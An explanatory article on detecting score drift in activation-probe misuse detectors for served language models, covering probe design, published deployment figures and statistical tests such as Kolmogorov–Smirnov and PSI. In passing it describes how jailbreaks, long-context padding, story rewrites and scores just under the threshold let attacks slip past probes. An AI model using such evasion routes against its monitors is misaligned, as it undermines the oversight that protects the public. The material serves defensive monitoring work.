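# Detecting score drift in deployed activation-based misuse detectors

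## What does an activation-based misuse detector score, and why can its scores drift?

Companies that serve large language models to the public screen the traffic for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One screening tool is the activation probe, a small classifier that computes a misuse score from the numbers a language model produces internally while it processes text. The probe usually scores one exchange at a time, meaning a user request and the model's reply. It flags the exchange if the score reaches a fixed value called the detector threshold. The service may then refuse the request, log the exchange for review or pass it to a check that uses more compute.

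Engineers fix the probe and its threshold before launch, using the data they have at the time, but users, attackers and the model all change afterwards. Score drift is a change over time in the distribution of a detector's scores, whatever its cause. It can be harmless, as when new customers write longer prompts, or it can be the first sign of an attack campaign, which is a set of related misuse attempts concentrated in time. Statistical tests for changes in distribution have existed for decades, but few studies have tried them on live misuse probes, so much of the evidence comes from offline datasets or other kinds of detector.

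### From activations to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, sums the products and adds a constant:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. If a toy model has three activations (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, 0.5, −2) and $b = -1$, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. This sum is the logit $z$, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.62.

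Probes are appealing because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models doing similar monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all 46 layers of a model, compared with roughly 8 billion for one pass through a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

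A probe produces one logit per token, but a monitoring team needs one score per exchange. The simplest way to combine the logits is to average them over all tokens, but this works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long text. Suppose 200 harmful tokens have logits of +5 and all other tokens have logits of −3. The average is +1 in a 400-token prompt but −2.92 in a 20,000-token prompt, which is close to the −3 that a harmless text would get.

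A running average avoids this dilution. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single unusual activation cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number. Their training also gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give intermediate scores to harmless openings, because the same opening can lead to a harmful reply or a harmless one.

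A detector with a running score flags an exchange if the score crosses the threshold at any token, so the natural number to store for drift monitoring is the highest running score reached. This maximum can only stay the same or rise as tokens are added, so longer exchanges tend to score higher even if nothing in them is worse. If the detector blocks a reply midway, the remaining tokens are never generated, and the stored maximum may be lower than it would have been for the full reply.

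Developers set the threshold in different ways. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses the score at which a probe flags 1% of a stored set of benign prompts. For their research comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for errors on ordinary benign traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for errors on benign security questions that resemble attacks.

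### Flag rate, error rates and AUROC

The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the detector flags, harmful or not. Anyone with the scores can compute it. The other two rates require knowing which exchanges were harmful: the false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

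$$\text{flag rate} = (1-\pi)\times\text{false-positive rate} + \pi\times\text{true-positive rate}$$

When π is tiny, the benign term dominates. For a detector with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.044%, more than 99.9% of flags are correct on a test set that is half harmful, but only 12% are correct on traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that such benchmark results will hold in deployment, since benchmarks are built with far more misuse than occurs in any deployment.

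Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful exchange scores above a random benign one. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to whether a deployed probe still works as intended. In the simplest case, described by Shire and Kim, a model update raises all scores equally. The ranking and AUROC stay the same, but some benign prompts that used to score just below the threshold now reach it.

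### Two documented deployments

Anthropic has published the most useful figures from a live deployment. Its Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. They focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The January 2026 version has two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score passes an escalation threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

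Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in shadow mode, scoring real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges was flagged. The two percentages come from different score distributions, the probe's own and the weighted combination's, and either can drift without the other.

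The 0.05% is a flag rate, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the proportion of all production queries that were refused. They report no labels for that traffic. Anthropic's blog post about the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, wrongly calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries", and an article from the United Nations University wrongly calls it a false positive rate. The mistake matters less for the size of the number than for what people infer from it. Benign flags are a subset of all flags, so if misuse is rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, and it could be well below if many of the flags were correct. The figure also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

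It is also an average over one month that included the year-end holidays, when the mix of users was probably unusual. A caption in the paper's appendix instead dates the refusal rates to the first week after deployment. One system's flag rate is also a poor guide to another's. The paper gives 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers and 0.073% for Anthropic's later implementation of the same generation. Anyone who needs a baseline would do better to measure their own.

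Kramár and colleagues provide the best evidence on how changing traffic affects probe scores, although their results are offline. They trained probes to spot cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google later deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They set every threshold on short prompts, then tested the same probes on very long ones, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

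| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average and maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention (learned weights on tokens) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted averages over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

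The plain average misses nearly every long attack because averaging over many tokens dilutes the signal. The moving average with a maximum catches these attacks, but it flags benign long prompts 13 times as often as benign short ones. The design in the last row, which the team selected for further work, does much better on both counts, even without training on long prompts, which had raised another probe's training cost 22-fold. How much a change in prompt length shifts the scores therefore depends heavily on how the probe combines tokens.

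Probes have spread beyond these two systems. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying them to flag potential cyber misuse in real time.

### Live scores as a mixture

The running example is a hypothetical service that handles one million exchanges a day, of which its detector flags 500. The volume is invented, but the flag rate of 0.05% matches Anthropic's published figure. For simplicity, the detector has one score and one threshold, with no second stage.

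Each day's scores come from two populations, benign exchanges and attacks. Let $F(s)$ be the share of exchanges that score at or below $s$. Then

$$F_{\text{live}} = (1-\pi)F_{\text{benign}} + \pi F_{\text{attack}}$$

where π is again the share of misuse. The flag rate formula above is this equation applied at the detector threshold. The monitoring team observes only the left-hand side. Each quantity on the right can change separately, and a change to the scoring machinery can alter both distributions together, which gives four causes of drift.

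Changes in benign traffic can shift $F_{\text{benign}}$. A new coding product may bring in long prompts, or a widely reported hack may lead thousands of people to ask how it worked. Based on the Gemini results, a rough estimate is that if a tenth of benign traffic switched from short prompts to very long ones, the moving-average probe's false-positive rate would rise from 1.01% to about 2.3%, with the same probe and threshold and no extra misuse.

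The amount of misuse can change while its methods stay the same. In this case, π changes but the two distributions do not, which statisticians call label shift. Because π is small, even doubling it changes only a small part of the live distribution.

Attackers can also change the kind of misuse, which shifts $F_{\text{attack}}$. Anthropic says jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, have evolved to exploit new weaknesses. Scores may rise or fall as a result. When Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to their short attack prompts, the plain-average probe's miss rate rose from 13.69% to 70.48%. The selected probe's miss rate fell from 8.58% to 2.41%, so those jailbreaks apparently made attacks easier for it to detect. But when a language model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them. A campaign that uses an effective new method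 may therefore cause no visible increase in high scores.

Finally, scores can drift when the company changes the model, the serving system or the prompt template, which is the fixed text and formatting that a service wraps around each user's message. The probe reads activations, so anything that alters them alters the scores of both benign and harmful exchanges, even if users' messages stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, and Shire and Kim both tested frozen probes on updated models. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Retraining the detector has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, which the company does not describe as a probe, cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in testing.

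Serving faults can also shift scores, or remove them entirely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a configuration flag meant for internal use switched off both the blocking classifiers and their logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. Comparing score distributions would not have revealed the fault, because the affected exchanges produced no scores. Catching this kind of fault requires comparing the number of exchanges served with the number scored.

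These causes can look alike. To use invented numbers for the running example, suppose that 100 of the million exchanges on a normal day are harmful, and that the detector flags 60 of them along with 440 benign ones.

| Hypothetical day | Harmful exchanges | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| More benign prompts that resemble attacks | 100 | 60 | 500 | 560 |
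| Misuse doubles, same methods | 200 | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| Model update raises all scores slightly | 100 | 70 | 490 | 560 |
| Misuse doubles, new method halves detection | 200 | 60 | 440 | 500 |

Three of these days have 560 flags, each for a different reason. On the last day, misuse has doubled, but the flag count is the same as on a normal day.

### Why labels are scarce and late

With a reliable label for each exchange, a team could compute π and both error rates daily and see which had changed. The main obstacle is that harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a reviewer who read 1,000 random exchanges a day would find a harmful one about every ten days. Reading the 500 flagged exchanges would turn up harmful ones much faster and show how many flags were correct, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the attacks that scored below the threshold.

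The provider's staff often cannot read the exchange afterwards. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

Reviewers who can read an exchange may still disagree about it. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also notes that capable attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Kramár and colleagues suspect labelling errors in their own cyber test data, even though security experts had curated parts of it.

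Developers partly get around the shortage by having a stronger model do the labelling. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. That classifier is also a detector and makes errors of its own. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method had uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Earlier statistics based on those methods' flags would have counted such conversations as benign.

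The contractor incident illustrates how slow labelling can be and how few transcripts people may label. To check for misuse while the classifiers were off, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. In total, they read 92 transcripts for a review covering 133 million exchanges, the oldest of which dated from May 2025.

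## How do the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the population stability index compare live scores with a reference?

Without prompt labels, a monitoring team can still compare recent scores (the live window) with stored scores from a period it considers normal (the reference window). Two common statistics for this are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a general measure from the 1930s, and the population stability index (PSI), which comes from consumer lending. Each summarizes the difference between the windows as one number, and the team must decide how large a value should trigger an investigation. Most of the published evidence on that decision comes from bank credit scores, simulations and website experiments, not from misuse probes.

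### Choosing the reference window

Anything unusual in the reference window distorts every later comparison. A window that covers the year-end holidays, as Anthropic's shadow-mode month did, may make ordinary January traffic look like drift. If the window contains an attack campaign, the first alarm may come when the campaign ends.

A service like the one in the running example probably gets more office work on weekdays and more private use at weekends, so comparing each Monday with the previous Sunday would show a change every week. The team can compare Mondays with earlier Mondays, or use whole-week windows and wait longer for each result.

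The reference scores should also come from the same model, probe and prompt template as the live scores. A model update alone can shift a frozen probe's scores, so the old model's scores are a poor baseline for the new model. After an update, the team has to collect a new reference or rescore stored exchanges with the new model. Comparing live scores with a newly collected reference cannot show whether the update itself shifted the scores, because both sets come from the updated model.

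A fixed reference window becomes outdated as customers change. After a year, the comparison may show a large but harmless difference that built up gradually and that everyone already knows about. A rolling window, such as the same weekday one week earlier, stays current but can miss slow drift. Suppose that each week another 0.14% of traffic moves above a certain score. With a million exchanges in each window, chance alone can produce a gap of about 0.19%, so the weekly comparison would usually miss the shift. After half a year, 3.6% of traffic would have moved, and a comparison with a fixed window would show it clearly. Running both comparisons takes little extra computation, since the scores already exist.

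### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Let $F_N(s)$ be the share of the $N$ reference scores that are at or below $s$, and $G_M(s)$ the same share for the $M$ live scores. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two at any score:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_N(s) - G_M(s)\right|$$

In a toy example, the reference scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and the live scores are 0.04, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Three of the five reference scores are at or below 0.10, but only one of the five live scores is. The gap at 0.10 is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and no other score gives a larger gap.

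Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, so the test needs a critical value, which is a value that $D$ exceeds only rarely when nothing has changed. For large windows, the value that $D$ exceeds in 5% of such comparisons is approximately

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{N+M}{NM}}$$

The constant comes from the limiting distribution in MIT's course notes *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015). If the two distributions are the same, the chance that $D\sqrt{NM/(N+M)}$ reaches a value $x$ is close to $2e^{-2x^2}$, since the further terms are negligible here. Setting $x$ to 1.358 gives 5%.

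This holds for any continuous score distribution, because $D$ depends only on the order of the scores. A probe's logits therefore give the same $D$ as the 0-to-1 scores computed from them. Rounding the scores to two decimals creates ties, which may lower the true false-alarm rate below 5%. Very small windows can also make a rate of exactly 5% impossible. With 20 scores in each window, the nearest achievable rates on either side of 5% are 3.35% and 8.11%, according to the MIT notes.

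The critical value is 0.061 with 1,000 scores per window and 0.0019 with a million. Lengthening only the reference lowers it by a limited amount, because the noise in the live window remains. If the live window is one day of a million scores, extending the reference from one such day to seven lowers the critical value from 0.0019 to 0.0015, and even an infinitely long reference would not bring it below 0.0014.

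### The population stability index

PSI starts by dividing the range of scores into $B$ bins. If $q_i$ is the share of reference scores in bin $i$ and $p_i$ the share of live scores, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

No term can be negative, since the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose each bin holds 10% of the reference scores, and in the live window the lowest bin falls to 7% and the highest rises to 13%. The lowest bin contributes −0.03 × ln 0.7 = 0.0107 and the highest contributes 0.03 × ln 1.3 = 0.0079. The other bins are unchanged and contribute zero, so PSI is 0.019.

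The formula is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is $\sum p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, and it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ trade places. Adding the two directions removes the asymmetry:

$$\sum p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}+\sum q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}=\sum (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace this symmetrized form to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1948.

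PSI depends on how the scores are binned. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend bins that each hold an equal share of the reference scores and advise against equal-width bins for skewed distributions. Misuse scores are likely to be very skewed, because most exchanges are harmless. Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1 might put nearly all traffic in the lowest bin, and PSI could not detect movement within that bin. PSI also requires fixed bin edges. If software recalculates the edges from each day's live scores so that each of ten bins holds an equal share, every bin will hold 10% every day and PSI will always be near zero.

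The PSI formula fails when a bin is empty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the sum becomes infinite. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with simulated loan customers. The bin for very large balances held nobody in the reference sample and a handful of people in the later one. PSI was infinite, although the underlying distribution had not changed and the two samples overlapped by 99%.

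Potgieter and colleagues leave out any bin that has no live scores, which keeps PSI finite but ignores the emptied bin. Another common fix is to replace zero with a small constant, but PSI then depends on the constant chosen. If a bin has 0.1% of live scores and no reference scores, it contributes 0.002 with a constant of 0.0001 and 0.007 with a constant of 0.000001. Merging the bin with its neighbour avoids this arbitrary choice. So does the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays finite when one side is empty. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was slightly less sensitive than PSI in small samples. With 200 scores per window, it detected a modest shift 27% of the time, compared with 32% for PSI.

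### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Many users judge PSI by two fixed cut-offs. Below 0.10 they assume no important change, between 0.10 and 0.25 they look more closely, and above 0.25 they consider rebuilding the model. The earliest source that Potgieter and colleagues could find is a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who gave the numbers in an example and did not derive them from any error rate. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, complained that later users applied the cut-offs without knowing how often they would cause false alarms or miss real changes.

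The cut-offs have nevertheless spread from banking to general machine-learning software. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *Population Stability Index* repeats 0.1 and 0.25, while Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses 0.1 and 0.2. A PSI of 0.22 is therefore moderate by Alibaba Cloud's cut-offs but severe by Minitab's.

If the scores follow a normal distribution and every score rises by the same amount, PSI before binning equals the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.10 then corresponds roughly to a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, and a PSI of 0.25 to a shift of 0.5, both of which are large for a whole population.

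### How large is PSI when nothing has changed?

Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo answered this in 2020. If both windows come from the same distribution, then approximately

$$\text{PSI} \sim \left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

Here $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-square variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, meaning the sum of the squares of $B-1$ independent standard normal variables. It appears because $\ln(p/q)$ is close to $(p-q)/q$ for small differences, so PSI is close to $\sum(p_i-q_i)^2/q_i$, a sum of squared sampling errors whose size depends on $1/N+1/M$. The degrees of freedom are $B-1$ rather than $B$ because the shares must add up to 100%, so the last share follows from the others.

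Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, each with 500 observations in ten bins. PSI averaged 0.0183, and the formula gives 0.0180.

A chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom has a mean of 9 and exceeds 16.92 in 5% of cases. This gives the following PSI values for ten bins and two windows of equal size, with the KS critical values for comparison.

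| Scores in each window | Average PSI with no change | 5% critical value for PSI | 5% critical value for KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 | 0.0019 |

With 100 scores per window, PSI averages 0.18 when nothing has changed, which the usual rule counts as a moderate change. PSI exceeds 0.10 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the formula is less accurate in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 scores against an exactly known reference, for which the formula also gives 19%, and PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials. A probe team could have this problem if it splits traffic finely, for example by customer or language.

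With 1,000 scores per window, a PSI of 0.10 almost never occurs by chance, but the cut-off can miss real changes. In another of Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations, the second window's scores were a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and at this window size the chi-square test detected the shift 96% of the time. The true PSI for such a shift is only about 0.06, which counts as no important change under the usual rule.

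When the score distribution has not changed, going from 10 bins to 20 more than doubles the average PSI, so a cut-off that suits 10 bins is too low for 20. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least 400 scores in the smaller window and at least five expected scores in every bin, and suggest simulation when a team cannot meet those conditions.

If the score distribution has not changed, PSI tends to fall as sample size grows, as the table shows. If it has changed, PSI settles near the value for the two true distributions as the windows grow. Minitab's manual instead states that PSI tends to rise with sample size and that larger cut-offs may therefore suit larger samples.

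### Which changes does each test pick up?

PSI ignores the order of the bins, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. KS depends on the order because it adds up differences from the lowest score upwards. For example, ten bins that each start with 10% of traffic could change in two ways. In one, each of the five lowest bins loses one percentage point of traffic and each of the five highest gains one. In the other, the losses and gains alternate from bin to bin. PSI is 0.010 in both cases, but the KS statistic, measured at the bin edges, is 0.05 for the general rise and 0.01 for the alternating pattern.

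With 2,000 scores per window, the critical values are 0.017 for PSI and 0.043 for KS, so only KS would detect the general rise. With 10,000 scores, both tests would detect the rise, but only PSI would detect the alternating pattern. For a probe, KS is better suited to detecting a model update that raises all scores, while PSI is better suited to detecting a new group of users whose scores cluster in a few narrow ranges.

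Results from eBay fit this pattern, although they concern assigning users to experiments, not detector scores. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a system that randomly assigns users to 100 groups, each meant to receive 1% of them. In simulations with about three million users, they raised the share of up to five randomly chosen groups by about 0.09 percentage points. PSI detected all 100 of these faults, and KS detected 73.

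PSI also gave no false alarms on 306 real experiments without faults, compared with one for KS and 31 for Pearson's chi-square test. This advantage comes mainly from the critical value, since PSI and Pearson's statistic are nearly equal for small differences, though Nie and colleagues present it as an advantage of PSI. eBay knows the expected shares exactly, so the factor in the formula should be $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of users. The comparison used $2/n$, which doubles the limit, and the company settled on $1.5/n$ in production. With millions of users per experiment, it could use the higher limit and still catch the faults it cared about.

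### When is a difference large enough to matter?

In the running example, with a million exchanges a day and ten equal bins, PSI exceeds its 5% critical value if about 1,300 exchanges move from the lowest bin to the highest, but reaches 0.10 only if about 65,000 move. Staff using the significance test would investigate a change in 0.13% of traffic, while staff using the usual 0.10 cut-off would ignore a change in 6% of it. Fixed cut-offs take no account of sample size, and significance tests on large windows detect differences too small to matter.

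du Pisanie and colleagues give a simple example from banking. If men made up 50% of customers when a bank built its model and make up 50.5% of 100,000 customers later, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. This means that chance would produce a difference at least that large only 0.15% of the time. Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. If it came from a sample of 100,000 as well, the p-value would be about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level. Yet few bankers would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

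Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the chi-square formula by using a KS test to compare their 10,000 simulated PSI values with the theoretical distribution. The largest gap was 0.0145, with a p-value of 0.030. They describe this as no significant deviation, although it is significant at the usual 5% level. Their practical conclusion is still sound, because a gap of 1.5 percentage points makes little difference to an alarm limit.

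One response is to report the size of the change alongside the test. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two distributions' shares in each bin. An overlap of 95% means 5% of the traffic would have to change bins to make the distributions match. In one of their simulations, six customer attributes each shifted by about five percentage points. The overlaps were between 93% and 96%, while PSI ranged from 0.008 to 0.024.

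Overlap is easy to explain to people who must act on it, but it too is noisy in small windows. Two windows of 100 scores each, sorted into ten bins, would overlap by only about 83% on average even if the underlying distribution had not changed. du Pisanie and colleagues also propose a measure based on effect sizes, which express each bin's change relative to the natural spread of the data. A cut-off of 0.1 picks out the attributes that changed in one simulation, but another simulation requires 0.05, so this measure also relies on a rule of thumb.

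Potgieter and colleagues go further and build the tolerance into the test. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is

$$\text{PRS}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

The PRS is the approximation to PSI from the chi-square derivation, so the two give similar values for small changes. Unlike an ordinary test, which checks whether the distributions are exactly equal, the PRS tests whether any bin's true share has moved by more than a tolerance $\delta$ that the user chooses in advance.

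If the true shares have moved, $n$ times the PRS follows a non-central chi-square distribution, where $n$ is the number of live scores. A larger change shifts this distribution further to the right. The size of the shift, $\lambda=n\sum(p_i-q_i)^2/q_i$, depends on the true shares, which the user does not know. The method therefore assumes the worst case within the tolerance, where every bin is off by $\delta$. For ten equal bins, this gives $\lambda=100n\delta^2$.

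The method then sets two limits for the PRS. If the change is within the tolerance, the PRS should exceed the upper limit at most 5% of the time, and a PRS above that limit means the user should rebuild the model. If every bin has moved by twice the tolerance, the PRS should fall below the lower limit only 10% of the time. Between the limits, the user monitors more closely. The user can adjust the percentages and the factor of two.

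Suppose the team in the running example decides to tolerate changes of up to half a percentage point per bin. Then $\lambda$ is 2,500 and the upper limit is about 0.0027, compared with 0.000017 for an exact-equality test that treats the reference as known. Because the limit allows for all ten bins changing at once, a change confined to two bins can exceed the tolerance without causing an alarm. One bin could gain about 1.2 percentage points and another lose the same amount, more than double the tolerance, before the PRS reached the upper limit.

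The tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend would not help this team much. They base $\delta$ on the sampling error of a bin's share, using 0.7 times that error in their banking examples. For a million scores in ten bins, $\delta$ is 0.02 percentage points, or about 210 exchanges per bin. The upper limit rises only from 0.000017 to 0.000024, so the test still detects trivial changes. A team with large windows should choose $\delta$ based on the size of change that matters to it. Because the theory assumes that the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, the team should also check the resulting limit by simulation.

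Potgieter and colleagues compare the methods on real data from a South African bank. In six cases with 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, the usual PSI cut-offs flag one case for attention and none for a rebuild. The KS test puts all six cases at the most serious level, the PRS puts four there, and the chi-square version of PSI puts three. The authors conclude that the PRS works well at every sample size, but two features of the comparison weaken that conclusion.

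The PRS treats the reference as exact, while the PSI test it is compared with allows for sampling error in the reference, which doubles the PSI limit. If both tests had treated the reference as exact, PSI would have signalled the most serious level five times, more often than the PRS. In every case, the published counts rise steadily from the first category to the last, which gives the KS statistic its largest possible value for those counts. If the counts were sorted before the test was run, the results exaggerate the KS test's sensitivity.

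A team can add a tolerance to KS more simply, by requiring $D$ to exceed both its critical value and a minimum size. With a minimum of 0.01, an alarm in the running example would mean that the number of exchanges on one side of some score had risen by at least 10,000 a day. The critical value would still guard against noise in small windows, but both it and the chi-square formula assume independent scores, and one user's exchanges are often related. With a minimum that large, changes confined to the 500 exchanges a day that reach the detector threshold could not trigger an alarm.

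## Why can these tests miss a change among the highest scores?

Suppose one day the detector in the running example flags 650 exchanges instead of 500, with total traffic still at a million. The 150 extra flags could have a harmful or a harmless cause, but most teams would want to know about a 30% rise. The flag count shows the rise clearly, while the KS statistic and PSI barely change.

### 150 extra flags in a million exchanges

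If flags are rare and independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A team that knows the mean well, for example from months of stable traffic, can measure the rise against that alone:

$$\frac{650-500}{\sqrt{500}} = 6.7 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If the only reference is a single earlier day with 500 flags, that day's count is noisy too, and the two variances add:

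$$\frac{650-500}{\sqrt{500+650}} = 4.4 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Both results would be very unlikely by chance, although real flags are not fully independent. If flags came in bursts of five from the same user, the variance would be five times as large and the 6.7 would fall to 3.0.

For the other two statistics, assume that the 150 flagged exchanges replace ordinary ones spread evenly over the score range. The share of scores below the detector threshold then falls from 0.9995 to 0.99935. Ignoring sampling noise, this gap of 0.00015 is the largest at any score, which makes it the KS statistic. The critical value for two windows of a million scores is 0.0019, about 13 times as large. The flag count would have to reach about 2,400 before the gap at the threshold could cause an alarm. The KS test would also miss a detector that stopped flagging anything, because the gap would be only 0.0005.

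With ten equal bins, the top bin gains 150 exchanges and loses 15, while each of the other nine loses 15. The approximation to PSI for small changes, given in the previous section, then yields

$$\frac{0.000135^2}{0.1} + 9\times\frac{0.000015^2}{0.1} \approx 0.0000002$$

The 5% critical value is 0.000034, more than 160 times as large. The top bin normally holds 100,000 exchanges, so the extra flags change its size by just over 0.1%.

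Giving flagged scores their own bin makes the change much easier to detect. That bin's share rises from 0.0005 to 0.00065, which adds 0.00015 × ln 1.3 = 0.000039 to PSI. PSI is now just above the critical value for eleven bins, 0.000037, but still about 2,500 times smaller than the customary cut-off of 0.10. With only two bins, flagged and unflagged, PSI is the same but the critical value drops to 0.0000077, because the other bins no longer add noise. This two-bin test is nearly the same as comparing the two flag counts directly.

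The KS test can miss a change among the highest scores because it applies one limit to the whole distribution, although the noise varies greatly across it. Between two windows of a million scores, the share below the median varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.0007. At the detector threshold, the standard deviation is 0.00003. A KS alarm requires a gap of 2.7 standard deviations at the median but 61 at the threshold. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) explain in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* that the largest gap tends to occur near the centre, where it can hide a smaller but more significant gap in the tail.

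### Counts above several cut-offs

The simplest remedy is to count the scores above each of several fixed cut-offs. The table shows how easily a team that knows the usual counts well could detect the same 150 extra exchanges at four such cut-offs.

| Exchanges usually above the cut-off | Standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1.5 |
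| 1,000 | 32 | 4.7 |
| 500 (the detector threshold) | 22 | 6.7 |

Cut-offs below the detector threshold are useful because attackers' exchanges may score just below it. If all 150 did so, the flag count would stay at 500, but the count above the cut-off that 1,000 exchanges usually exceed would rise by 4.7 standard deviations. A cut-off that only 100 exchanges usually exceed would be better for detecting a small campaign with very high scores.

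Each additional cut-off adds a chance of a false alarm. Four tests at the 5% level could together give false alarms on up to 20% of days, so the team would test each at 1.25% to keep the total at or below 5%. This is somewhat stricter than necessary, because the counts overlap and tend to rise together.

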